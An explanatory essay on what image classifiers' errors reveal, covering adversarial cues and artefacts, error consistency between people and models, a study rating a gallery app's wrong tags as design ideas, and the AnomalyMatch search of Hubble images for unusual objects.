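They also doubted that anyone could guess the label when the changes are spread invisibly across a whole photograph, and suggested that this was due to the limits of human eyesight. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight can't be the main explanation, since networks can also be fooled by changes to an object's colour or pose, which people see clearly. Their article also describes an experiment in which people saw altered photographs for about 70 milliseconds. The alterations pushed people's answers slightly towards the machine's, but their accuracy fell by less than 10%.

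### Artefacts, such as lens flare

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that some of the hidden cues may be artefacts, a third possibility besides meaningless noise and real patterns. Artefacts are repeatable patterns that arise from the way an instrument interacts with the world. Lens flare, for example, produces bright spots in a photograph that don't correspond to any object in the scene but aren't random. They could mislead someone who doesn't know what causes them, but a photographer can use them to work out where the sun was.

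Buckner also mentions the Doppler effect, which makes a passing train's horn seem to change pitch. Forecasters use the effect to measure how fast a storm is approaching. In neural networks, researchers had already traced the faint checkerboard patterns in pictures from early image generators to the way those generators enlarged images.

The hidden cues may instead belong to the objects themselves. Many animals have four types of colour receptor and can see contrasts in a bird's feathers that most people can't. Buckner thinks networks may sometimes have a similar advantage, but that researchers can't tell which hidden cues are artefacts until they have classified the cues and found out what produces each kind.

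An altered photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" still shows a panda, so the label is an error whether the network responded to an artefact or to a real pattern. The difference affects the remedy, because engineers might remove an artefact but keep a real pattern.

Covariate shift is part of the explanation, since cameras don't normally produce these pictures and removing the alteration restores the original label. But it only explains why the cue misleads the network in the altered picture. The relabelling experiment suggests that the same cue was already in ordinary photographs, where it helped the network classify them correctly.

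A useful but previously unknown cue could also be a productive novelty if it held up on an independent check. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment did not include such a check, because its test pictures came from the same collections as its training pictures. A camera setting or compression method more common in pictures of frogs would have been a useful cue in both. Researchers could repeat the experiment with test pictures from other sources. If the network trained on relabelled pictures then did no better than guessing, while an ordinary network still did well, the hidden cues would probably be artefacts of the original collections.

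Buckner similarly recommends applying many different methods to the same data to see whether the same pattern appears. However, this can't expose an artefact that is already in the data. So when an adversarial image fools several networks that all learned from the same photographs, that is weak evidence that its cue is real.

A fooling image may also be valuable for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues entered some of theirs in a selective competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and displayed them. Their acceptance might support a claim that misclassifications can be creative, but it doesn't show whether the cues are real.

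### Do current models and people misread the same pictures?

If networks rely on cues that people can't see, the two should also make different mistakes on pictures that nobody designed to fool them. Two systems with the same accuracy can fail on entirely different pictures, so researchers compare them picture by picture. A common measure is error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

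Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures that a person and a model both get right or both get wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. With unrelated errors, both would be right on 64% of pictures and both wrong on 4%, so $p_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.68. If the observed share is 0.84, then $\kappa$ is 0.5, out of a maximum of 1. In *LAION-C* (2025), a test with heavily distorted pictures, $\kappa$ for people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45.

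Low error consistency with people can reflect a model's high accuracy rather than a difference in how it processes images. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) explains that error consistency necessarily falls towards zero as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, since a model that makes no mistakes can't share any with people. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) mentions a proposal to rescale the measure so that it depends less on accuracy.

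In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped distorted pictures by how difficult people found them. People's errors matched other people's errors better than any model's did. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text, most consistently came closest to matching people's errors. With mild distortions, several models were nearly as likely as another person to choose the same wrong label as a given person.

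The gap between people and networks can be much wider when researchers select pictures on which networks fail. *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks* describes a test in which people and networks matched views of the same three-dimensional object. On the trials chosen to be hardest for a group of ImageNet networks, the networks averaged 14% accuracy, while people stayed above 83%.

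Training networks to resist adversarial changes does not necessarily make them process images more as people do. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared nine networks trained this way with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. The networks' average similarity to one another was 0.69. Their average similarity to the monkeys' brains was 0.27, slightly lower than that of ordinary networks.

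Current vision-language models are also vulnerable to adversarial images, although their ordinary errors are the most like people's. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) found in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* that changes too small for people to notice could substantially alter how several openly available models described a picture.

Sometimes a system misclassifies an image because the image itself is ambiguous. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* reports that every model in a test of skin images misclassified the same 823 images. If the models' errors had been unrelated, they would have shared about three at most. Shared training data or similar designs could also explain the overlap. Comparing the models with doctors helps to check this, because doctors learned to read skin in other ways. The study concludes, as its title states, that experts make errors on these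 images too, and that the images are ambiguous.

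## Misclassifications rated as design ideas

The gallery app on a Samsung phone once tagged a photograph of a moth as fashion, and foam clogs floating in water as animals. Hoorn (2022) argued in *Erroneous AI-classification Systems Produce Creative Design Ideas, Predicting Level of Innovation Value* that such tags, which most people would call mistakes, are creative, and asked 40 designers to rate them.

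### Why an error might be creative

Hoorn starts with the middle layers of a network, which respond to parts such as wheels or eyes. Hoorn says that at this stage one object's features often fit several categories, so a car's wheels can match a pair of eyes. The last layers then assign a single label, which is sometimes wrong.

Designers make such links on purpose. Hoorn thinks it is inconsistent to call a link a metaphor when a designer makes it and a fault when a machine does. On this view, a classification is wrong only relative to a particular system of categories.

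During a talk, Hoorn's robot labelled a microphone an ice cream when it was near the mouth, a tie when it was in front of the chest and a baseball bat when Hoorn pointed with it. Hoorn also reports that AlexNet classified a planetarium as a mosque and an old camera as a pencil sharpener. According to a tourist website, the architects of the National Planetarium in Kuala Lumpur made it resemble a mosque. A New York company sells a pencil sharpener shaped like a camera.

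People designed the planetarium and the sharpener without help from AlexNet, so these cases show only that a wrong label can match an idea people value. ImageNet's 1,000 categories allow 999,000 ways to mistake one for another, and someone looking for a product that matches a particular mistake has a reasonable chance of finding one. A fair test would search just as hard for products that match random pairs of categories.

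The point about taxonomies is true but limited. "Fashion" might be the right tag for a moth in a system that sorted pictures by whether their subject would look good as clothing. But someone has to choose the system before the app tags any pictures, and then apply it to all of them. If we could pick a new system to justify each wrong tag, no tag could ever be wrong. Hoorn doesn't need to deny the error, since a tag that misidentifies the animal can still inspire a good coat.

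A person who says that a tulip looks like ice cream also knows that it is a tulip, whereas the app's output doesn't show that it identified the moth. Hoorn accepts this difference and suggests addressing it with an accurate classifier that first names a fish correctly, then loosens its criteria and proposes "hat".

### Forty designers and twenty wrong tags

The 40 participants all had doctorates and worked at Hoorn's school, the School of Design at The Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Each viewed a portfolio of 20 photographs with the app's wrong tags. Hoorn told half of them that the ideas came from a student called Sam, and the other half that Sam was a creative AI. Participants told the experimenter aloud whether they found each idea creative and whether they found it innovative, on a scale from 1 (totally disagree) to 6 (totally agree). An idea counted as creative or innovative if its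 average rating was significantly above the midpoint of 3.5.

| | Told that a student had the ideas | Told that an AI had the ideas | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas that counted as creative | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| Ideas that counted as innovative | 14% | 0% | 25% |

The 38% and 14% must be based on 21 items rather than 20, because 8 and 3 out of 21 round to those figures and no whole number out of 20 does. The extra item was a fashion sketch by Hoorn that combined a fish hat, a moth coat, a lampshade skirt and shoes shaped like clothes irons. The other percentages fit 20 items.

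For the ideas that counted as creative in at least one group, the average innovativeness rating was nearly the same in the student group (3.99) and the AI group (3.98). These averages don't support the conclusion that designers refuse to call a machine's ideas innovative, although the 0% suggests it. The AI group disagreed more (a standard deviation of 1.00, against 0.61), which makes it harder for an idea to pass a significance test. Hoorn's direct comparison of the groups also found no significant difference.

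The groups hardly agreed on which ideas were best. The correlation between their rankings was 0.04 for creativity and 0.19 for innovativeness, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Five ideas counted as creative in both groups, compared with about four expected by chance.

Hoorn attributes this to a bias in favour of human ideas, but the ratings may just have been noisy. Splitting each group at random and comparing the halves would help to decide between these explanations. If the two halves of a group agreed with each other but not with the other group, the difference between the groups would probably be due to what Hoorn had told them.

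The wording differed too. The student group read that the moth "seems a fashionable fur coat", while the AI group saw the computer tag "fashion fur coat". Hoorn quotes other tags as broad as "Food" and "Buildings". If the app's tag for the moth was only "fashion", a person added the words "fur coat".

Hoorn also says that the app passed a version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. The evidence is that the two groups' creativity ratings were about four times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. But both groups saw the same machine-made tags, and nobody had to tell a machine's ideas from a person's, so the experiment tested whether a claim about the source changes the ratings.

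### Did creativity explain innovativeness?

Hoorn concludes that the creativity of the best ideas explained 60% to 80% of their innovativeness. The paper's own figures are lower.

| Participants | Standardised coefficient | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups (40 people) | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Both groups without outliers (36) | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Student group (20) | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Student group without outliers (18) | 0.76 | 0.57 |

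With a single predictor, the share of variation explained (R²) is the square of the standardised coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.80 means that creativity explained about 64% of the variation. The claimed range of 60% to 80% matches the unsquared coefficients. Squaring them gives the correct range, 38% to 65%.

Even the corrected figures compare people rather than ideas. Hoorn averaged each person's ratings over the best examples, so the correlation means that people who gave high marks for creativity also gave high marks for innovativeness. If one person rated everything 5 and another rated everything 3, the correlation would be strong even if no idea was better than any other. A proper test would compare the 20 ideas, preferably with one group rating creativity and another rating innovativeness.

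The experiment was meant to support six hypotheses:

1. Putting things in the wrong category lies at the basis of creativity and can have innovation value.
2. Lucky accidents are an important stimulus to creativity.
3. Errors are errors only within one particular system.
4. Errors become lucky finds when someone looks at them creatively.
5. Creative behaviour can occur without awareness.
6. Creativity is an inherent part of processing information, in people and machines alike.

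The ratings give some support to the second half of the first hypothesis and to the fourth, since some designers saw promise in some of the tags. The third hypothesis is mostly a matter of definition. The fifth and sixth follow only if one already assumes that a wrong tag is a creative act, and nobody measured how often lucky accidents lead to good designs.

In December 2022, Hoorn presented a later version at a conference, titled *Computer-vision Classification-algorithms Are Inherently Creative When Error-prone*. Its abstract relies on 40 designers' ratings of 20 mistakes, as the preprint does, but makes the broader claim that neural networks are "inherently creative" because they work by association and similarity. It omits the Turing test and the prediction of innovation value, which the preprint's abstract includes. It also describes the participants as "top-ranking designers", though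 the preprint gives a ranking only for their school.

### Would random labels do as well?

Hoorn chose the 20 examples, so the ratings can't show how often the app's mistakes are interesting. Hoorn reports that everyone could agree with 20% of the tags and compares this with human brainstorming, where about 10% of raw ideas reach the next stage. But unlike the raw ideas, the tags had already been selected. If Hoorn had picked the 20 from 400 wrong tags, the four that everyone could agree with would be a success rate of 1%.

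It is also unclear whether the app was responding to similarity, because Samsung would not explain how it works. Something in the background might have produced the moth's tag, just as grass probably led a tagging program to tag empty hillsides as containing sheep.

A more decisive experiment would start with a random sample of photographs that a well-understood classifier gets wrong. Each photograph would have four possible captions in the same wording, such as "this looks like a coat":

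- the classifier's wrong label
- a wrong label drawn at random from the same label set
- a comparison made up by a designer who had not seen the classifier's answer
- the correct label

Each judge would see a photograph with only one of its captions and would not know where any caption came from. Separate groups would rate how new, how surprising and how useful the ideas were.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
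|---|---|
| The classifier's wrong labels do no better than random ones | Any odd pairing works, and the judges supply the connection |
| They beat random labels but not the designers' comparisons | The classifier finds resemblances that people value, but designers find better ones |
| They do as well as the designers' comparisons | The classifier is a useful source of ideas in its own right |
| Correct labels do just as well | The ratings reflect the photographs or the judges' generosity |

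The second result seems the most likely. With patterned fooling images, people usually preferred the machine's label to a random one, but hardly preferred it to labels that shared a feature with the picture. However, those experiments measured resemblance, and a label that closely resembles the picture can still be a dull design idea, as when several of Hoorn's participants found a bridge tagged as a railway too obvious.

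A caption's rating is also a poor guide to what a designer could do with it. As one participant said, "Design is not just putting together some wild ideas." Researchers could extend the experiment by giving designers the captions to develop and asking new judges to rate the resulting designs.

In *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026), AI models' creativity ratings correlated with people's only slightly less when the models misidentified a drawing (0.43) than when they identified it correctly (0.49). Neither correlation is high enough for the models to replace human judges, so people should do the rating. The more the models' written reasoning dealt with originality, the lower their ratings tended to be compared with people's.

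### New, surprising and valuable

In *The Creative Mind*, the philosopher Margaret Boden defined creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable. An idea may be new only to the person who has it, or new in history.

A wrong label can easily surprise people, and a random one probably does so more often. It may also be new, though Hoorn's experiment did not include a search for earlier moth coats or lampshade skirts. Value is harder to achieve and would best distinguish a good misclassification from a random one.

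Hoorn's participants made a similar distinction when asked afterwards what the two words meant, describing creativity as free association and innovation as new ideas with a practical use. Their innovativeness ratings are therefore the study's closest measure of value, and fewer ideas passed on that scale. These ratings are still only opinions about the ideas' prospects, since nobody made the shoes or tried to sell them.

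Some researchers estimate creativity without considering value. In *Estimating Image Creativity*, Chhetri and Healey (2026) predicted people's creativity ratings of images from novelty, surprise and arousal (how strongly an image stirs the viewer). On the images they tested, their estimates were statistically equivalent to the human ratings. By this standard, a striking misclassification could count as creative even if it were useless.

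### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

*Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* (Delacroix, 2021) describes two replies by the mathematician Alan Turing to the objection. In 1950, he took it to mean that machines can't surprise us, and answered that they often surprised him because his own hurried calculations were wrong. In a 1951 radio broadcast, he said that if a program did something interesting that its makers had not anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated something.

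The moth tag would probably meet Turing's second standard. It is unlikely that anyone at Samsung planned it, and some designers found it interesting.

But Delacroix argues that originality and surprise are different. A toddler constantly does unpredictable things, and an unrecognised artist may do original work that surprises no one. Turing's miscalculations gave him only trivial surprises, which come from people's limited ability to process information. Other surprises make people question how they understand themselves or the world.

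Delacroix adds that someone has originated something only if that thing has a future, for example because others take it up and develop it. By this standard, the classifier has not originated anything with the moth tag so far. Delacroix also cites Boden's view that creative autonomy includes the ability to question and change the rules. A classifier with a fixed label set can't do that, as it can't even add a label.

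*What is Creativity?* (2023) gives a modern version of Lovelace's objection: computers follow their instructions exactly, which doesn't seem creative. The objection is less convincing for a neural network, because engineers specify how it learns but don't write a rule that connects moths with coats. But an output isn't creative just because nobody planned it. A network can also learn to connect grass with sheep without such a rule, and few people would call that shortcut original.

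### Innovation Engines

A classifier can also help create things by judging them. Nguyen and colleagues used one to score pictures in the program that produced their patterned fooling images, a method they called an Innovation Engine. The program kept the highest-scoring picture so far for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Each time it altered a picture, the new version replaced the stored one in any category where it scored higher.

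A picture that began in one category could become the best in another, so pictures from easy categories could be starting points for harder ones. A university art show accepted the resulting works, and one of them won an award there.

*Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, by Lehman, Risi and Clune, extended the method to solid objects. Their program drew each object from six angles and multiplied the network's six confidence scores, so an object needed a high score from every angle. Six scores of 0.9 give 0.53, but lowering one of them to 0.1 reduces the product to 0.06. A full run tested 2.5 million objects and took about three weeks on a gaming laptop.

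The team printed a few of the objects in coloured sandstone and gave the network photographs of them. The top label for the hammerhead shark was "hammer", and "hammerhead" ranked eighth. Hoorn would presumably call the top label creative, but it could just as well mean that the print was a poor likeness of a shark.

Lehman and colleagues included the kind of comparison that Hoorn's experiment lacked. They asked 23 people 20 questions, each about one category, such as "starfish". People ranked three pictures by how much they resembled the category: one that the network had assigned to it with high confidence, one with moderate confidence, and one that the network had confidently assigned to a different category. The third picture did not rank first overall on any question. The network's confidence therefore reflected a resemblance that people could see, at least in the categories where the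 search had worked well, which were the only ones tested.

Lehman and colleagues write that an Innovation Engine shows what Boden calls exploratory creativity, because it searches a large space of possibilities, but not what she calls transformational creativity, because its standard for what is interesting never changes. *Breaking the Mould* (2020) describes an attempt to achieve transformational creativity by evolving images over repeated rounds until they broke with the system's earlier style. The study cautiously suggests that the system may have achieved a limited form of it.

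### Artists and designers at work

Some artists make work using a classifier's short list of labels. In *LAVIN*, a virtual reality work by Zhang and Luo (2023), a camera films the surroundings and a network classifies everything as one of 50 everyday objects. Its labels guide the visitor through a world of abstract shapes based on those objects. Many of the labels must be wrong, but the work uses them to show how the network categorizes the world, so no single label has to be a good idea.

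Van der Burg, Akdag Salah and colleagues (2022) studied how a designer could work with an object detector that made mistakes. The designer documented her own decisions, and the team describes the detector's mistakes as surprises that she could perceive and interpret. The study shows in detail how a mistake can enter a design process, but with only one designer's account, we can't tell whether another source of surprises would have worked as well.

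In *Classification, Slippage, Failure and Discovery* (2021), the artist Marc Böhlen describes training a classifier on photographs from one grocery store and testing it on two others. It was right about 90% of the time overall but did much worse on canned goods and drinks. Looking at the pictures, he noticed that a store with poorer customers tended to stock large cans of uniform size, while one with richer customers had more small ones. He concluded that the errors had revealed an economic difference.

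A distribution shift quite plausibly caused the errors, which drew Böhlen's attention to something he had not been looking for. But three stores are too few to link can size to income, and the stores arranged their shelves differently. Recording can sizes in many more stores, without using the classifier, would test the link independently.

Designers can now use a model to generate unusual comparisons deliberately, so a misclassification would have to compete with these as a source of ideas. *Mining Contextualized Visual Associations from Images for Creativity Understanding* (2025) presents a method for writing creative captions at five levels of increasing abstraction. At three of these levels, people judged that more than 90% of the captions fitted the picture acceptably.

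### Does the creativity lie in the viewer?

A sceptic could say that the app only produced a wrong tag and that people supplied all the creativity. One of Hoorn's participants made a similar point, saying that "it depends more on what the observer does with it". Another, who believed that an AI had tagged a picture of ice cream as a desert, said of the idea, "If it were a human, I would find it creative."

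Viewers do contribute a great deal, so the best reply is to compare cases where their contribution is the same. If the same designers produced better work from a classifier's wrong labels than from random ones, the difference would have to come from the labels. People often divide creative work this way too. When one person in a meeting proposes 20 ideas without knowing which are good and another picks the best, we still say the first person contributed.

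However, the reply establishes less than Hoorn wants. A cloud shaped like a dog can also inspire a drawing, and we don't call the cloud creative. There is more reason to call a classifier creative, because it has learned from many pictures which things look alike, but finding a resemblance is only part of having a creative idea.

Hoorn compares the app to a robot that walks without being aware of it. But Boden's definition requires a creative idea to be valuable, and a movement doesn't have to be useful to count as walking. The app had no way to assess value. It tagged the moth as fashion and the floating clogs as animals, and a person had to decide which of the two was worth showing to designers.

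## A search of the Hubble archive: from unexpected scores to new objects

In astronomy, an unexpected output can lead to an object that other people can examine, whereas the designers who rated a gallery app's wrong tags could only give opinions about their value. In *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, O'Ryan and Gómez (2025) set out to search Hubble Space Telescope images for protoplanetary disks, which are disks of gas and dust around young stars where planets can form. Seen edge-on, such a disk looks like a hamburger or a butterfly, and published samples contain at most 25 of them.

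The search found no new disks, but the program, AnomalyMatch, gave high scores to merging galaxies and to gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into an arc or ring. O'Ryan and Gómez, of the European Space Agency, changed their plan and ended up with hundreds of unusual objects that they could not find in the literature.

### Score, rank, label, retrain

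AnomalyMatch is a classifier with two labels, "anomaly" and "nominal" (meaning ordinary). O'Ryan and Gómez began with three pictures of edge-on disks, a set of ordinary pictures and a huge number of unlabelled ones. The ordinary pictures showed single galaxies, crowded star fields and camera faults. The two researchers then repeated four steps:

1. They trained the network on the labelled pictures and a sample of the unlabelled ones.
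2. The program gave each unlabelled picture a score between 0 and 1 and ranked the pictures.
3. They looked at high-ranking pictures and labelled them "anomaly" or "nominal".
4. They added these pictures to the training set and trained the network again.

Three examples are far too few for ordinary training. Gómez, Ruhberg and colleagues (2025), in *AnomalyMatch*, explain how the program also learns from unlabelled pictures. The training penalty has two parts:

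$$L = L_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{unlabelled}}$$

The first part is the usual cross-entropy, and $\lambda$ is set to 1. For the second part, the program makes two copies of each unlabelled picture, one with a mild change such as a flip and one with heavy changes to things like angle and brightness. If the network is more than 95% confident about the mild copy, the program treats that answer as the correct label for the heavy copy. For example, if the network gives the mild copy 97% for "nominal" but the heavy copy only 60%, the penalty is $-\ln 0.6$, or 0.51. This trains the network to give both copies the same label, but if it is confidently wrong about the mild copy, it is trained to repeat the mistake on the heavy one.

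The network had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, so it needed only brief training in each round. In a test with everyday objects, Gómez and colleagues found 522 of 625 target pictures among the top 1,000 with 50 training steps per round, but only 461 with 500. They think longer training made the network fit the first few labels too closely.

The high scores for mergers and lenses were errors under the original aim of the search. O'Ryan and Gómez could have labelled these pictures "nominal", and the program would have learned to rank them lower. Instead they labelled them "anomaly" and widened the category to include anything with an unusual shape. This deliberate concept shift changed the correct label for pictures of mergers. They then retrained the program and applied the wider definition to the whole archive, rather than just using it to excuse a few odd results after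 the fact.

The clearest case of an unexpected score involves lensed quasars. A quasar is the very bright centre of a distant galaxy, and a foreground galaxy can act as a lens that splits its light into several points. The program gave a lensed quasar a high score in the first rounds of training, before O'Ryan and Gómez had given it any examples. They added one to the training set and found four more, but all five were already in the literature.

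Later high scores were less surprising because, by the end, the program was mostly finding the kinds of object that the researchers had taught it to find. The final training set had 1,400 pictures, of which 375 were anomalies, including 178 mergers and 63 lenses. Mergers made up 47% of both the training anomalies and the final list, though this match may be partly a coincidence, since mergers are fairly common.

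### From 99.6 million pictures to 1,339 objects

The archive search scored 99.6 million cutouts, small greyscale images each centred on a catalogued Hubble source, in two and a half days. O'Ryan and Gómez had not checked whether the scores worked as probabilities, so they used them only to rank the cutouts and inspected the top 5,000.

Many of these showed the same object, because the catalogue often splits one large galaxy into several entries. The researchers removed any cutout centred within 10 arcseconds of another (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), which left 1,339. Each cutout is only 7.5 arcseconds wide, so this rule also counts a pair of merging galaxies as one object and may have removed some separate neighbours. O'Ryan then sorted the remaining objects by type.

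| Kind of object | Found | In the literature | Not in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy mergers | 629 | 212 | 417 |
| Gravitational lenses | 140 | 54 | 86 |
| Arcs of light bent by galaxy clusters | 39 | 19 | 20 |
| Overlapping galaxies at different distances | 39 | 26 | 13 |
| Jellyfish galaxies, which trail gas behind them | 35 | 17 | 18 |
| Lensed quasars | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ring galaxies formed by a collision | 2 | 0 | 2 |
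| Edge-on protoplanetary disks | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Seven other kinds | 75 | 29 | 46 |
| Odd galaxies that fit no other kind | 164 | 60 | 104 |
| Objects that defied classification | 43 | 0 | 43 |
| Ordinary objects | 163 | 60 | 103 |

The published figures don't all agree. O'Ryan and Gómez give the number of new lens candidates as 86 in one place and 138 in another. Subtracting the 54 known ones from the total of 140 gives 86. Their counts also add up to 1,336, not the published total of 1,339.

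There is a larger discrepancy in the headline result. ESA/Hubble's *Researchers discover hundreds of cosmic anomalies with help from AI* (2026) announced more than 1,300 "true anomalies", more than 800 of them new to the literature. But O'Ryan had judged 163 of the 1,339 to be ordinary, which leaves 1,176. The table lists 749 objects that were both unusual and missing from the literature, so the count passes 800 only if it includes ordinary galaxies that nobody had written about.

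The search found no new disks, but there were probably few to find. Hubble does not survey the sky evenly, because astronomers apply to point it at particular targets. A protoplanetary disk rarely appears by accident in the background of another picture, so any disk in the archive was probably photographed because someone already knew about it. Pictures of these disks are also rare in the one colour filter that the search used.

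### Missing from the literature

To find out which objects were new, O'Ryan and Gómez looked up each position in SIMBAD, a database that links astronomical objects to papers. They searched within 3 arcseconds and followed up any matches using an online sky atlas.

This check can show that an object is already known, but it is weaker evidence that an object is new. Some papers list their finds in long tables that a database may not have linked to each object. Other people had also searched this archive. Gómez and colleagues mention an earlier project that found 252 lens candidates in it, and O'Ryan had created the cutouts for a 2023 search for mergers. An astronomer may also have requested a Hubble picture because of the object in it but not yet published anything.

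An object can be absent from the literature without being interesting. The share with no reference was 66% for mergers, 61% for lenses and 63% for ordinary objects. Most galaxies are unremarkable, and nobody has written about them. A claim to have found a new lens therefore depends mainly on whether the object is a lens.

### Expert judgement and follow-up

O'Ryan made that decision from the picture and any papers about the object. ESA/Hubble reports that both researchers inspected the top-ranked sources, but O'Ryan is the only expert classifier named in the paper. O'Ryan helped build the program and knew that every picture had a high score, which could have made an ambiguous smudge look more like a lens. A stricter test would mix in randomly chosen cutouts and have several astronomers classify the whole set without seeing the scores.

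Some mistakes are hard to avoid with pictures alone. A spiral arm can resemble the arc of a lens, and two galaxies at very different distances can seem to be colliding. O'Ryan and Gómez looked for tidal features, the streams of stars that gravity pulls out of merging galaxies, but had no distances to confirm that the galaxies were close together. The 417 new mergers are therefore provisional too, though they have been treated with less caution than the lenses.

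A later search with the same program used more judges. Dima, O'Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *High-Redshift Gravitational Lens Discoveries in JWST NIRCam using AnomalyMatch*, searched 614,015 cutouts from the James Webb Space Telescope, starting from 11 known lenses. Four experts graded the resulting 58 candidates, putting 16 in the highest grade, 16 in the middle one and 26 in the lowest. Thirty-seven of the candidates were not in earlier catalogues, but only nine of these got the highest grade. If the 86 Hubble candidates are of similar quality, a large share may be doubtful.

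Experts can disagree even about good examples. The 11 training lenses came from a group of 17 that an earlier survey called "spectacular" and that more than half of 32 experts reportedly classified as lenses at first inspection.

Confirming a lens requires evidence beyond the original picture. Astronomers split the light into its colours to measure redshift, which indicates distance. If the arc is much farther away than the galaxy it surrounds, a lens is the likely explanation. They can also check whether a plausible amount of mass in the galaxy would bend light into the observed shape. In *DESI Strong Lens Foundry IV*, Lin, Toro Bertolla and colleagues (2025) used an instrument on the Very Large Telescope in Chile to confirm lens candidates from another project in this way.

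As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a confirmation of any of the 86 Hubble candidates. O'Ryan and Gómez released the positions and pictures of all their objects so other astronomers can follow them up, but there is a lot of competition for telescope time. In November, UBC Science's *Dark matter hunting satellite reveals record number of cosmic ’magnifying glasses’* (2026) announced 15,000 new potential lenses.

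### Did the ranking do better than chance?

O'Ryan and Gómez did not classify a random sample for comparison, but we can roughly estimate how many lenses one would contain. Gómez and colleagues cite forecasts that the Euclid space telescope will observe 1.5 billion galaxies and reveal about 170,000 lenses, or one in every 8,800 galaxies. At that rate, 1,339 random galaxies would include about 0.15 lenses, whereas the Hubble list has 140 candidates. If only one in ten of these were real, the list would still have about 90 times as many lenses as expected in a random sample.

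This comparison favors the program because Hubble often points at galaxy clusters, where lenses are more common. The list may also include objects that the researchers had labelled for training, since the total of five lensed quasars seems to include the one they added. Neither problem is likely to account for a factor of 90.

The program's results are more mixed in tests with known answers. Gómez and colleagues simulated three rounds of labelling on images of everyday objects and galaxies.

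| Collection | What counted as an anomaly | Share of all pictures | Share of the top-ranked 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | One category, such as hourglasses | 1% | 76% |
| Galaxies in four shape categories | One of the four categories | 25% | 94% |
| Galaxies judged by volunteers | Galaxies that at least 90% of volunteers called odd | about 1.4% | 12% |

The result for everyday objects probably benefits from the network's earlier training on ImageNet, the source of those pictures. In the galaxy test with four categories, the "anomalies" were not rare. The last test is the most like a real search. Its 12% comes from runs that started with six odd galaxies and 394 ordinary ones. That rate is about nine times better than chance, but most of the top-ranked galaxies were not odd by the volunteers' standard. Gómez and colleagues noticed that some of these looked unusual and had narrowly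 missed the 90% cut-off, so part of the shortfall may come from the labels.

The same test showed that the program can miss ring galaxies. It gave them low scores, probably because the training pictures did not include any. In the Hubble search, galaxies large enough to fill a cutout also got low scores, and the researchers' image processing was not ideal for faint features such as the tails of jellyfish galaxies. Nobody has counted the unusual objects ranked below the top 5,000, so we can't tell from the list how common any kind of object is.

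### Maps of influential pixels

A program could rank lenses highly for a bad reason, such as a camera setting that astronomers often use when they photograph galaxy clusters. To look for such shortcuts, O'Ryan and Gómez made maps of the pixels that had most influenced the scores. They used a method called SHAP, which divides a score among the parts of a picture:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[f(B_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - f(B_i^{\pi})\right]$$

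Here $f$ is the score when only some parts are visible, $n$ is the number of parts, and $B_i^{\pi}$ is the set of parts already visible when part $i$ appears in the order $\pi$. The formula averages the change in score from adding part $i$ over all orders.

In a picture with two parts, an arc and a galaxy, the score might be 0 when both are hidden, 0.6 with only the arc visible, 0.1 with only the galaxy visible and 0.9 with both. Revealing the arc adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.7. The galaxy adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its share is 0.2, and the two shares add up to the full score of 0.9. A real cutout has 22,500 pixels, which can be revealed in far too many orders to check them all, so software can only estimate the shares.

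The maps looked sensible for the three correctly identified anomalies that O'Ryan and Gómez examined. The influential pixels were on the arc of a lens, the tidal features of a merger and the butterfly shape of a disk.

O'Ryan and Gómez also made a map for an ordinary galaxy that the program had wrongly scored as an anomaly. It highlighted the galaxy's bright core and a loosely wound spiral arm that looked like a tidal feature. This map is as sensible as the others, although the score was wrong. A map can show that a program used the background or a camera fault, but it can't establish that a curved streak is a lensed galaxy rather than a spiral arm. They also published only five maps, too few to rule out shortcuts in the rest of the list.

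### Sorting unlabelled pictures into new categories

AnomalyMatch put everything unusual under one label, and O'Ryan sorted the results. Other programs try to sort automatically. He, Liu and Han (2025), in *Category Discovery*, contrast this automatic sorting with out-of-distribution detection, which flags unfamiliar pictures but doesn't group them.

In generalized category discovery, a program gets some labelled pictures from known categories and a larger set of unlabelled pictures from both known and new ones. It has to recognise the known categories and group the remaining pictures. He and colleagues compare this to botanists using labelled specimens to sort a new collection, recognising known species and grouping the plants that may belong to new ones.

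A simple baseline is a version of k-means clustering. A network turns each picture into a list of features, and the program places one centre per category among these lists. Labelled pictures always stay with their category's centre, while each unlabelled picture joins the nearest centre. The program then moves each centre to the average of its pictures and repeats until the groups stop changing.

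Many newer methods, such as SimGCD, train a classifier with outputs for both known and new categories. Training uses labelled pictures for the known outputs. For the new outputs, it can favour consistent predictions across different versions of the same picture.

Both approaches usually require the number of categories in advance, which a real explorer would not know. He and colleagues describe one method that estimates this number by hiding the labels of some known categories. It then tries different totals and chooses one that recovers the hidden categories well and produces compact, well-separated groups. The researchers consider estimating the number an open problem.

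### Scoring a group that has no name

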